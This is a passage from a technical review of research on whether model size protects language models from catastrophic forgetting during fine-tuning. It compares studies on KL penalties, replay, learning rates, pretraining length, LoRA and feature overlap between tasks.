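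The final scores give even less reason to think that size protects a model. The 14B model started two points ahead of the 7B model but finished nearly two points behind it, and slightly below the 1.5B model's score before any fine-tuning. A developer who chose the largest model for its general ability would have lost that advantage after training on 1,000 examples.

The larger models did learn slightly more. The team scored the new tasks with BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. Every model started at around 81 points, and the largest gained 0.6 points more than the smallest. Some of the extra forgetting may result from the extra learning, but 11.6 more points of forgetting is a lot for such a small gain.

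A more serious concern is that the team trained every model at the same learning rate, 0.0001, chosen in preliminary runs on the 3B model. That rate may be too high for the 14B model, in which case its weights changed more than the task required. The average over six benchmarks also doesn't show which abilities each model lost. After training on short headlines, a model might stop producing complete programs or following formatting instructions even if it has lost no knowledge.

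### What happened when the models could not move far

Riemer and colleagues then added a KL penalty, with three coefficients, to keep each model's outputs close to those of the original. They also tried replay, adding one passage of ordinary web text for every training example. The table shows how many points each size lost on the general benchmarks, and the average gain on the new tasks across the four sizes. A negative loss means general ability improved.

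| Training | Loss, 1.5B | Loss, 3B | Loss, 7B | Loss, 14B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or replay | 9.3 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 20.9 | 2.5 |
| KL coefficient 0.001 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 2.7 |
| KL coefficient 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| KL coefficient 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Replay only | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| Replay and KL coefficient 0.01 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

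With a coefficient of 0.01, no model lost more than 2 points, and forgetting no longer varied systematically with size. The models still made more than half of their original gains on the new tasks. With a coefficient of 0.1, forgetting was close to zero at every size, but the models also learned much less from the new tasks.

The larger models may have forgotten more because they moved further, and the penalty may have prevented this by holding them in place, but the result doesn't establish that explanation. The weakest penalty cut forgetting by about half at every size, and the largest model still lost more than twice as much as the smallest. The trend disappeared only when almost no forgetting was left, which would have made any difference between sizes hard to see. Riemer and colleagues don't report how far each model moved, which would test the explanation directly.

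The runs with a KL penalty and no replay allow a rough comparison at similar amounts of new learning. With a coefficient of 0.01, the four models gained between 1.5 and 2.2 points on the new tasks, and forgetting ranged from 0.1 to 2.0 points with no consistent relation to size. With 0.001, they gained between 2.5 and 3.0 points, and forgetting rose steadily with size from 5.1 to 11.9 points. Forgetting frontiers drawn from these runs would lie close together for modest learning and spread apart under the weaker penalty, with the larger models forgetting more.

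Replay reduced forgetting in every model, but it helped the smallest most, removing 76% of the forgetting at 1.5B and 59% at 14B. The gap between them therefore widened in relative terms. Even with seven passages of web text per example instead of one, the 14B model still lost 7.5 points. Replay made size almost irrelevant in the experiments on pretraining loss, but here it left the larger models at a clear disadvantage, perhaps because ordinary web text does little to preserve skills that a model learns after pretraining, such as following instructions.

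### Distance moved as a predictor of forgetting

If forgetting depends on distance, distance should predict it across training methods. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested this in *RL's Razor* by comparing supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate answers from an outside source, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. They trained the 3B version of Qwen 2.5 Instruct with each method on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, then tested it on the same six benchmarks that Riemer and colleagues later used. Reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but lowered the benchmark scores much more.

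To find out why, the team designed an experiment small enough to run hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. During fine-tuning, the network could name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so it could be perfectly accurate in many different ways. The team checked which measure of change in the network best predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing.

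The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks, measured on the new task. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (*R*² = 0.96), and runs from both training methods fell on the same curve. The reverse form of KL, which Riemer and colleagues used as a penalty, explained 93%. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%, and changes in the internal activations explained 52% to 55%. Two models whose weights move equally far can therefore forget very different amounts.

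A further test supports the idea that distance matters more than the training method. When the team used supervised fine-tuning with the correct labels that would move the digit network least, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The team also fine-tuned the language model only on its own correct answers, and the results were much like those of ordinary reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from training on answers the model was already likely to give.

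Let *p* be the model's original probabilities over possible answers, and let *S* be the set of correct answers, with total probability *p*(*S*). Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling their probabilities gives a new distribution, *q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*)/*p*(*S*) for each correct answer *y*. The reverse KL divergence between *q* and *p* is −log *p*(*S*), and it is larger for any other distribution that is always correct. The smallest divergence needed to reach perfect accuracy is therefore −log 0.4, or about 0.92 nats, for a model that starts out right 40% of the time, and about 0.36 nats for one that starts out right 70% of the time.

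This suggests that size might help, since a larger model is usually right more often before training and so has to change less. But supervised fine-tuning trains the model towards specific answers it didn't generate, which may be far from its own even when its own were correct. A larger model trained this way could therefore lose the advantage of starting out more accurate.

The size comparison in the appendix of *RL's Razor* fits this account. The paper repeats its supervised fine-tuning on chemistry questions with the 3B, 7B and 14B models. The larger models started with better general ability, but the trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities did not improve. At every size, high accuracy on chemistry came with a substantial drop on the benchmarks of earlier abilities.

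A poor choice of learning rate for one model size is less likely to explain this result than Riemer and colleagues' result. The team's procedure for supervised fine-tuning covers five learning rates, four batch sizes and two lengths of training, and it draws each model's frontier from the best runs. But the comparison covers only one new task, and the team presents it as three fitted curves without estimating how much forgetting differed between sizes. It is good evidence against a large benefit from size, but it could miss a small one.

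The link between distance and forgetting is also less certain in language models than in the small network. In the language models, the curve explained 71% of the variation. The main experiments used a single model size, and the team did not compare the curves across sizes. If a given distance causes the same forgetting in a 3B and a 14B model, size can matter only by changing how far a model moves. If the larger model can move the same distance with less damage, size offers some protection of its own. The team says it doesn't know how the relationship behaves in the largest models or why moving on one task damages another.

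### Abilities, default behaviour and following a format

The studies so far reduce forgetting to an average over a few benchmarks. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, separated it into three kinds:

- **Competence** is what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, solving problems or working in several languages.
- **Default preferences** are what it tends to do when nobody specifies otherwise, such as how readily it refuses, how much it writes and whether it uses bullet points.
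- **Protocol compliance** is how reliably it carries out instructions about the form of its work, such as producing valid structured data, calling software tools or citing sources correctly.

A single score can hide large differences in how fine-tuning affects a model's abilities. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a harder version of MMLU and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

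Thede and colleagues trained seven models on legal or medical data and tested them on 28 benchmarks. The small models were Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, both with 4 billion parameters. The medium ones were Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Qwen 3 (14 billion), and the large ones were Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen (80 billion). They reported each result as a percentage change from the same model's score before training.

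The team found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting across most capabilities. The clearest exception was citation, where smaller models lost more. Supervised training on instructions and answers made all three model families worse at naming the right source, although the models still used citations and formatted them correctly. The team suggests that citing sources may require more capacity than other skills.

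The results for individual capabilities contain several weaker patterns, and all of them favour the larger models.

| Kind of loss | Losses mainly in small and medium models | No consistent pattern with size |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Mathematics | Code, reasoning, other languages |
| Default preferences | Attempting underspecified tasks, completeness of answers | Refusing unsafe requests, use of formatting |
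| Protocol compliance | Citing the right source, valid structured output | Following instructions |

These patterns are hard to attribute to size because the size groups contain different model families. Gemma changed more than the other families on several measures. For example, its tendency to attempt underspecified tasks fell by 55% after supervised training. Because the study includes no large Gemma model, any loss that is especially severe in Gemma will appear to be a feature of small and medium models. The large Qwen model also differs in design from the smaller ones because it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

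A model's family often predicted how much its behaviour would change better than its size did. Supervised training on legal data cut the length and detail of answers by 39% in Gemma and 36% in Llama, but by only 3% in Qwen. Some of these changes may be desirable, since a lawyer might prefer shorter answers. Thede and colleagues don't treat every change in default behaviour as damage.

Refusing unsafe requests is the default behaviour that matters most for safety. Direct preference optimization (DPO) made Llama models about 7% worse at it and Qwen models about 1% worse, with no clear dependence on size. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, using a frozen copy of the original model as a reference.

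Despite its effect on refusals, DPO caused much less change overall than supervised training. When Thede and colleagues matched the two methods for the amount and mix of data, learning rate and batch size, average performance fell by 2.7% with DPO and by 12.7% with supervised training. This difference was more consistent than any between size groups. They attribute it to DPO's reference model, which discourages large departures from the original model. That fits the idea that distance from the original model governs forgetting, though they did not measure that distance.

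Other experiments in the study support the same conclusion. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising the learning rate improved legal performance and increased forgetting, as did giving LoRA larger matrices. The choice of data had less predictable effects. Replacing the legal training data with a general collection protected some capabilities and harmed others, as did mixing general examples into the legal data, so general data was not reliably safer than specialized data.

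All seven models used the same learning rate for a given training method, as in Riemer and colleagues' experiment, and this affects the comparison between sizes. So does reporting results as percentages of the starting score, because the same absolute loss then looks smaller in a model that started higher, as Thede and colleagues acknowledge. The percentages give the larger models a slight advantage, which makes their failure to do better stronger evidence that size does not protect against forgetting.

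### Released models point slightly the other way

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 already released models with the versions they were built from. They counted the questions that the original version had answered correctly and the released model got wrong, and corrected for guessing. Larger models mostly forgot less, though the differences were small.

- When developers continued pretraining a general model on code or mathematics, forgetting was low to moderate, and larger models forgot marginally less.
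- When developers taught a model to follow instructions, forgetting was again low to moderate and tended to fall with size. Losses were greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge.
- When developers trained instruction-following models on small collections of worked reasoning, forgetting was minimal, and slightly lower in larger models. This group included models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.
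- When developers used large collections of worked reasoning, no single factor explained the results, including size.

Harmon and colleagues count forgotten answers as a share of all questions, so a larger model, which answers more questions correctly at the start, has more answers to forget. Larger models still forgot slightly less, which makes the first three results somewhat more convincing.

In the fourth group, the training data seems to have mattered more than model size. Models trained on a broad mixture of subjects forgot a low to moderate amount, while those trained narrowly on programming problems forgot a lot. Part of that loss was in the format of the answers. When multiple-choice options were numbers, some programming models gave the number instead of the option's letter. A different method of reading the answers might have found much less forgetting.

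Riemer and colleagues propose that studies disagree about the effect of size because they use different amounts of data. In their view, larger models forget less when training continues on a very large body of text, and more when fine-tuning uses a small dataset. The results for continued pretraining fit this explanation. The results for fine-tuning on small collections of worked reasoning don't, because the models forgot little and the larger ones forgot slightly less.

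The kind of answer in the training data may explain forgetting better than the amount of data does. Headlines and one-line questions are very different from the long, careful answers that an instruction-following model gives by default, so learning to produce them could require a large change in behaviour. Worked reasoning may be closer to what the model would already write. This explanation would also fit the finding that training on a model's own correct answers causes little forgetting, but neither study measured how much its models' behaviour changed.

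The survey of released models is also the least controlled of these comparisons. Developers choose their own data and settings, and they may adjust them for each model size or discard versions that forget too much, so a larger model that forgot less may have been trained better. Because the survey reflects these choices, it is probably the best guide to how much forgetting users of released models will encounter, and it found considerably less forgetting than most laboratory experiments on sequential fine-tuning did.

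## What must be held equal when model sizes are compared

The findings for and against an effect of size could all be correct if the models differed in more than size. Four other differences might matter: how much spare capacity pretraining left, how long pretraining lasted, how the researchers set the learning rate and the amount of new training, and how well each model learned the new task. The evidence is strongest for the learning rate. In one family of models, the version with 12 billion parameters forgot far less than the version with 160 million at a low learning rate, but about twice as much at a higher one. Spare capacity and long pretraining help explain why some small models forget so much, but not why Riemer and colleagues found the most forgetting in their largest model.

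### Spare capacity

Marek and colleagues argue that a small model pretrained on a lot of text has little capacity left, so it can absorb new information only by overwriting old information. They cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters can hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes, and one with 1 billion parameters can hold 250 to 500 megabytes.

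How full a model is also depends on how much text it was trained on. Marek and colleagues pretrained one 6-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter (about 120 million tokens) and another on 17,000 (about 100 billion). The first had one bit of storage for every 5 to 10 training tokens, and the second had one for every 4,250 to 8,500. A 1-billion-parameter model would have to train on 17 trillion tokens to reach the second model's ratio. These ratios are only a rough guide to how full a model is, because text is repetitive and nobody knows how many bits a model stores from each token.

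The team then fine-tuned both models on Spanish. To protect the models' English, it applied a KL penalty on text they had generated. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve only by getting worse at English. To check that this was a real limit, the team also trained models of the same size on mixtures of the two languages from the start. None of them could predict both languages well, so better protection of the old knowledge would not have solved the problem.

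Marek and colleagues pretrained models of different sizes to the same pretraining loss, then fine-tuned each one to the same loss on Spanish. The larger models forgot less. When the penalty was strong, the small models did not reach the target loss even after 100 passes through the data. Larger models also forgot less after fine-tuning on mathematical text, with or without replay, but replay reduced forgetting much more than size did.

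Matching the pretraining loss removes the common objection that the larger models were simply better to begin with. But a larger model needs less text to reach a given loss, so the larger models in this comparison were trained on less text. The experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of the amount of text. Most of the models were also tiny, with at most 46 million parameters.

Spare capacity poorly explains why the larger studies disagree. The smaller of Ibrahim and colleagues' two models had been trained on about 740 tokens per parameter and the larger on only 30, while Bethune and colleagues used about 100 at every size. Size helped far less in the first study, but it should have helped more if spare capacity were the main reason that larger models forget less, because the smaller model in that study had much less spare capacity than the larger one.

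It also can't explain the results of Riemer and colleagues, who fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples per task. If each example had 100 tokens and the model had to store 10 bits per token, the whole dataset would take up 1 million bits, at most 0.03% of what a 1.5-billion-parameter model can hold. Even a full model would not need to lose as much general ability as theirs did to store so little. Their runs with a KL penalty also suggest that the models had room for both the old abilities and the new.

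### Length of pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that pretraining a model for longer can make it perform worse after fine-tuning. They used copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, that its developers had saved at different points during pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy on a dataset of assistant conversations, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Before fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Its performance had fallen to that of a copy pretrained on half as much text.

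This seems to contradict Ramasesh and colleagues, whose image model had a better forgetting frontier the longer they pretrained it. The difference may arise because Ramasesh and colleagues measured loss of a task learned in fine-tuning, while Springer and colleagues measured loss of general abilities learned in pretraining. But both results could also come from the same process at different stages. Springer and colleagues pretrained small models (15 to 90 million parameters) on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer the model had trained. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, so more pretraining helps. Later, it becomes fragile faster than it improves, and this happens sooner if the noise is larger or the fine-tuning uses a higher learning rate.

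The team shows why this could happen in a simple two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Let σ be the strength of the next feature, *d* the width of the network and γ² the variance of the noise in each weight. Learning the feature lowers the loss by σ², but noise in that feature adds about 2*d*γ²σ, so the net change is about σ(2*d*γ² − σ). If 2*d*γ² is 0.1, learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the noisy network's loss by 0.2, while learning one of strength 0.05 raises it by 0.0025. Learning the weak features, which come last, can therefore raise the loss once something disturbs the weights.

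Model size affects when this reversal happens. In OLMo-1B it happened at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues did not see it in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo models at up to 3 trillion tokens, which is only about 430 per parameter. If the same ratio applied, the larger model would not reach the reversal until about 17.5 trillion tokens. Comparing the two sizes at 3 trillion tokens would make the larger one look more robust, although it might become just as fragile with proportionately more text.

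The learning rate may be part of the cause, along with the amount of text. Developers usually lower it as pretraining goes on, and Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this makes models fragile. Their explanation depends on sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves upward in the direction where it curves most. A given change to the weights can do more damage when sharpness is higher. In ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then stay near that value, so cutting the rate tenfold allows sharpness to become ten times as great.

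Two released models allow a test of this idea because their developers held the learning rate steady for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Rofin and colleagues found that a proxy for sharpness stayed flat in both models while the rate was steady and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In one of them, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the amount of text alone caused the fragility, forgetting should have grown throughout pretraining. The team says this evidence is only correlational.

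Springer and colleagues trained each of their small models on its own schedule, ending at a learning rate of zero, and the models with longer pretraining were nevertheless more fragile. But a longer schedule also includes more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't rule out the learning rate as a cause.

Length of pretraining could explain some of the cases in which larger models forget less. Developers often train every size in a family on the same text, so the smallest models get the most tokens per parameter. This would not explain Riemer and colleagues' result, which goes in the opposite direction, with larger models forgetting more. The pretraining learning rate might explain that result, since developers often use a lower rate for larger models, which could make them sharper and so more prone to forgetting. This is still a guess, because Rofin and colleagues compared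 copies of the same model rather than models of different sizes.

### Learning rate and the amount of new training

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how much a size comparison depends on the fine-tuning learning rate. Han, Song and Park trained each size of Pythia, a family of open models, on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and program code.

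| Learning rate | Forgetting, 160M model (nats) | Forgetting, 12B model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 1.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.0003 | 3.11 | 6.0 |
| 0.001 | 5.23 | 6.6 |

At the lowest of these rates, the smaller model forgot about 14 times as much as the larger one. At the other two, the larger model forgot more, but nobody would use the result, because training had left it worse at Korean than before. Still, the table shows that any shared rate favours some sizes over others. The best rate for learning Korean was 0.0001 for the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and 0.00003 for those with 6.9 and 12 billion.

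This strengthens the suspicion that the shared learning rate produced Riemer and colleagues' result. It isn't certain, because all four of their models learned the new tasks, and that rate was only a tenth of the best rate Han and colleagues found for LoRA on a small Qwen model. Since *RL's Razor* found no advantage for larger models even after a search over rates, tuning the rate might remove the reversal without revealing a benefit from scale.

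The learning rate can affect forgetting more than model size does, even among rates at which training works well. When Han and colleagues trained the 410-million-parameter model on program code, raising the rate from 0.00003 to 0.0001 increased forgetting from 0.08 to 0.32 nats, and training on ten times as many tokens at the higher rate increased it to 1.27. The 1.4-billion-parameter model also forgot 0.08 nats at the lower rate, so more than tripling the size made almost no difference.

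With the rate held equal, the effect of size on these two models depended on the new data. The larger model forgot more than the smaller one after training on mathematics (0.056 nats compared with 0.043) but less after training on Korean (0.51 compared with 0.66). The comparison covers only two models and doesn't control for how much each one learned.

Han and colleagues also question whether the largest models are stable at all. In their main comparison, they trained each model at the learning rate that taught it Korean best, except for the smallest model, which they trained at a lower rate because training collapsed at the best one. Forgetting fell from 1.45 nats in the smallest model to about 0.1 in the two largest. They argue that the largest were "underfed", because 40 million tokens of new training text is 0.25 tokens per parameter for the 160-million-parameter model and only 0.003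 for the 12-billion-parameter one.

To test the claim, they trained the two largest models on up to 160 million tokens.

| New tokens so far | Forgetting, 6.9B model (nats) | Forgetting, 12B model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 80 million | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 120 million | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 160 million | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Forgetting rose with more training but levelled off far below the small models' figures. By the end, the 6.9-billion-parameter model had been trained on 0.023 new tokens per parameter, close to the 0.028 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the shorter run. It had forgotten 0.31 nats, compared with 0.47 for the smaller model, but its learning rate was less than a third as high. The runs therefore show that more training causes more forgetting in large models, but they do not show that large models forget less mainly because they are trained on fewer new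 tokens per parameter.

The levelling off may come from the learning rate, which falls towards the end of a run. After 40 million tokens at the same peak rate, the 6.9-billion-parameter model had forgotten 0.24 nats in a training run that continued past that point, where the rate was still high, but only 0.11 nats in one that stopped there.

When models of different sizes are fine-tuned on the same dataset, the larger one gets less new data per parameter. The formula that Bethune and colleagues fitted suggests how much this might matter. For fine-tuning on scientific papers, it predicts that a 31-fold increase in model size would reduce forgetting about 13-fold with the dataset held fixed, but about 4.5-fold if the dataset grew in proportion to the model. The difference in data per parameter would then account for a good part of the benefit but not all of it. A developer with a fixed dataset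 has no reason to correct for it, because a larger model trained on that dataset would still forget less.

The learning rate and length of training matter so much partly because of how Adam, the usual optimizer, scales its steps. Each update is roughly η*m*/(√*v* + ε), where η is the learning rate, *m* is the recent average of a parameter's gradient, *v* is the recent average of its square, and ε is a small constant. If the gradient is tiny but always points the same way, *m* and √*v* are about equal, and the parameter moves by almost the full learning rate at every step.

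English words that never appear in the Korean text are in this position. At each step the model learns to make them slightly less likely, so the parameters that score them as possible next tokens, called output embeddings, keep drifting. When Han and colleagues froze the output-embedding parameters with the smallest gradients, forgetting fell by 31% to 51% in five of their six tests. They also stopped most of the drift by raising ε for the output embeddings alone. A parameter with a steady gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ moves at about 83% of the learning rate with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, but at 0.05% with an ε of 10⁻⁴. Raising ε removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, without making the models noticeably worse at learning Korean. It helps much less when the new data uses familiar vocabulary, as with English instructions, because the forgetting then occurs mostly elsewhere in the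 model.

### How well the model learned the new task

A model that learns more may forget more for that reason alone. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Damjan Kalajdzievski found in 2024 that the loss on the new data closely predicted forgetting. He fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with LoRA, either on instructions with answers written by OpenAI's models or on recent news articles. He measured forgetting by how badly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's choices on Wikipedia text. Each 0.1-nat fall in the loss on the new data came with a rise in forgetting of about 0.17 nats for the instructions and about 0.11 nats for the news. A straight line explained 94.5% of the variation in forgetting for the instructions and 97.4% for the news.

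Luo and colleagues found that larger models forget more, and Kalajdzievski reasoned that this is mainly because they learn the new data better. But his experiments varied the number of training steps and the rank of LoRA's added matrices, which sets how many parameters it trains, and not the size of the model. Riemer and colleagues' results fit his explanation badly, because the extra forgetting in their larger models was far out of proportion to the extra learning.

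The new-task loss alone also does not show which behaviours change. After training on the instructions, Kalajdzievski's model lost little accuracy on ARC but refused only 16 of 50 harmful requests, down from 32. When trained on the news articles instead, it lost more accuracy on ARC but refused 24 of the requests.

Rofin and colleagues show that models can learn the new data equally well and still forget different amounts. They fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters at a range of learning rates, then compared runs at the same training loss on the new data. The runs with higher learning rates had lost more general ability, and their internal activations had turned further from those of the original model.

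Suppose a step of size α lowers the new-task loss by *g*α − *h*α²/2, where *g* is the slope of the loss and *h* is its curvature, and rotates the activations by *c*α. The rotation per unit of improvement is then *c*/(*g* − *h*α/2), which grows with the step size. A step to the lowest point of the curve, where α = *g*/*h*, rotates the activations twice as far per unit of improvement as a very small step does. Greater curvature also increases this ratio, which would explain why sharp models forget more.

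A model trained with smaller steps needs more of them. Marek and colleagues found that, past a certain point, halving the learning rate doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting.

### The dispute over LoRA

The disagreement over whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning also stems from the problem of matching runs. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found less forgetting with LoRA when the new data was program code. After further training on 20 billion tokens of code, the model scored 0.617 on tests of its earlier abilities with LoRA and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. With mathematical text, the scores were nearly equal at LoRA's highest rank, 0.616 compared with 0.613.

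Weaker learning does not fully explain why LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well, and LoRA still forgot less. But at high learning rates, LoRA forgot more. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more in a 205-million-parameter model, but they used the same low learning rate of 0.00001 for both methods, and LoRA usually needs a higher one. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA substantially reduced performance on earlier tasks, and that adding a penalty recovered about 4 percentage points.

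Han and colleagues' experiments on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model show how easily the answer can change. All the runs used the same 40 million tokens of Korean.

| Method | Learning rate | Forgetting (nats) | Improvement on Korean (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0001 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| LoRA | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| LoRA with trainable output embeddings | 0.001 | 2.82 | 0.19 |

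Full fine-tuning was run at two learning rates. LoRA forgot 81% less than the higher-rate run but only 12% less than the lower-rate run, which also learned considerably more Korean. Much of LoRA's protection in this test came from freezing the output embeddings, as LoRA normally does. Training them too increased its forgetting 23-fold. LoRA's restriction to low-rank updates also helped, since full fine-tuning of a second model at LoRA's high learning rate was disastrous even with the output embeddings frozen.

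LoRA seems to forget less than full fine-tuning in many ordinary settings, but the size of its advantage depends on how well researchers tuned the full fine-tuning baseline. LoRA also makes model sizes harder to compare, because a fixed rank restricts a larger model more. For a square weight matrix of width *d*, LoRA with rank *r* trains a fraction 2*r*/*d* of the parameters that full fine-tuning does. At rank 16, that is 3.1% for a width of 1,024 and 0.8% for a width of 4,096.

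### The design of a fair comparison

A fair comparison has to start with pretraining, and no single choice makes two model sizes equal in every respect. The table compares a 100-million-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter model.

| Held equal | Pretraining text, 100M model | Pretraining text, 1B model | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total text | 20 billion tokens (200 per parameter) | 20 billion tokens (20 per parameter) | The larger model is less full and predicts text better |
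| Tokens per parameter | 2 billion tokens (20 per parameter) | 20 billion tokens (20 per parameter) | The larger model has read more and predicts text better |
| Pretraining loss | 20 billion tokens, for example | Fewer than 20 billion | The larger model is less full and has read less |

The best solution is to pretrain models of several sizes, each on several amounts of text, which separates the effect of parameter count from that of tokens per parameter. This is practical only for small models. Researchers who use released models can at least report each model's tokens per parameter and, where the developer has published it, the pretraining learning-rate schedule.

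Each model size needs its own search over fine-tuning learning rates, wide enough that the best rate is not at the edge of the range. The comparison should use the whole forgetting frontier for each size, not just the rate with the best new-task score. In one of Han and colleagues' Korean experiments, that rate improved learning by 0.6% over a lower rate but caused about four times as much forgetting. Each size also needs several random seeds, because the amount of Korean that the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned varied by up to 19% between seeds.

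Researchers can compare old-task losses at the same new-task gain. Marek and colleagues instead trained every model to the same final score. A larger model often starts closer to the target and so has less to learn, which may be an advantage for a developer who needs a certain score. Equal gain is the better test of whether the larger model forgets less for the same amount of learning. Gains near the top of a scoring scale may be harder to achieve, so both comparisons are worth reporting.

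Runs with replay would help identify the cause of any remaining difference. If a small model can learn the new task and keep its old abilities with replay, it had enough capacity for both, and its forgetting without replay must have another cause. If it still has to trade one for the other with replay at every learning rate, as the heavily trained 6-million-parameter model did at every penalty strength, it probably lacks capacity.

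## Why a larger model might suffer less interference between tasks

Several mechanisms could make a larger model forget less. Its features for different tasks might point in more distinct directions, or move less during training. It might use different units for different data, or settle in a flatter part of the loss, where a given change to the weights does less damage. It might also learn common tasks so thoroughly that they stop overwriting rare ones. Experiments on small networks give each idea some support, but they rarely show that it explains why size helps. Only the last of these mechanisms has been tested across a range of model sizes that includes language models above 1 billion parameters, and that test concerned pretraining.

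### Overlap between the features of two tasks

The simplest model of interference is linear. Suppose a network turns each input *x* into a vector of features *g*(*x*), and training then changes only the output weights θ, so that the output is θ · *g*(*x*). If the output on an input B is too high by *e*, one step of gradient descent on the squared error (halved, to keep the algebra tidy) changes the weights by −η*e* *g*(B), where η is the learning rate. The output on another input A therefore changes by

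Δ*f*(A) = −η*e* (*g*(A) · *g*(B))

When both feature vectors have length one, their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. A step that raises the output on B by 0.1 raises the output on A by 0.1 if the vectors point the same way and by 0.05 if they are 60 degrees apart. If they are 90 degrees apart, training on B does not change the output on A, however long it continues.

Real training also changes the features. But *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) found that in small image networks, the layers nearest the output changed most and caused most of the forgetting. After a ResNet learned a second set of five CIFAR-10 categories, its accuracy on the first set fell from 77% to 59%. A new linear classifier trained on the network's internal activations reached 76% on the first set, so most of the information about the old task had survived, though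 more of it came from the earlier layers than before.

They also tested the prediction about right angles in a small network that learned to tell cars from planes and then cats from horses, with its features frozen after the first task. When they rotated the second task's features away from those of the first, the network forgot less. At a right angle, its predictions about cars and planes stayed the same, even though the output weights changed a great deal. This shows that overlap between the tasks' features can cause forgetting, though the researchers set the overlap by hand in this network.

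Real tasks contain many inputs, so Ramasesh and colleagues used a measure called trace overlap in their 2022 study:

*S*_AB = Tr(*M*_AB *M*_AB^T) / √(Tr(*M*_AA *M*_AA^T) · Tr(*M*_BB *M*_BB^T))

The matrix *M*_AB holds the inner product of every input from task A with every input from task B, and Tr(*M* *M*^T) is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix *M*. The numerator therefore measures how strongly the two tasks' features align, and the denominator normalizes this by how strongly each task's features align among themselves.

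If each task has one unit vector, *M*_AA and *M*_BB are both 1 and *M*_AB is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the trace overlap is the squared cosine. It is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.5 at 45 degrees and 1 at 0 degrees.

Ramasesh and colleagues measured the features just before the output layer, after each network had learned the old CIFAR-10 task and before it trained on the new one. The overlap between categories from different tasks averaged 0.907 for a ResNet101 trained from scratch and 0.466 for a pretrained one. If each category were a single vector, those values would correspond to angles of about 18 and 47 degrees.

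Overlap also fell as pretrained ResNets and Vision Transformers grew larger. It showed no clear trend with size in ResNets trained from scratch, and it was lower in the transformers than in the ResNets. Forgetting followed much the same pattern, so overlap is a plausible explanation for it.

Still, 47 degrees is far from a right angle. In the linear model, 68% of an update's effect on one task would carry over to the other. The formula also doesn't subtract the average feature vector, so anything all images have in common raises every overlap, even if it has little to do with forgetting.

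### The worst interference between partly similar tasks

Less overlap does not always mean less forgetting. Suppose the linear model has the smallest weights that give the correct output of 1 on input A, and is then trained on input B until it gives the correct output *y* there. Its output on A changes by *c*(*y* − *c*), where *c* is the cosine between the two unit feature vectors.

| Cosine | Trace overlap | Change on A if B has the same answer (*y* = 1) | Change on A if B has the opposite answer (*y* = −1) |
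|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.68 | 0.466 | 0.22 | −1.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.907 | 0.05 | −1.86 |
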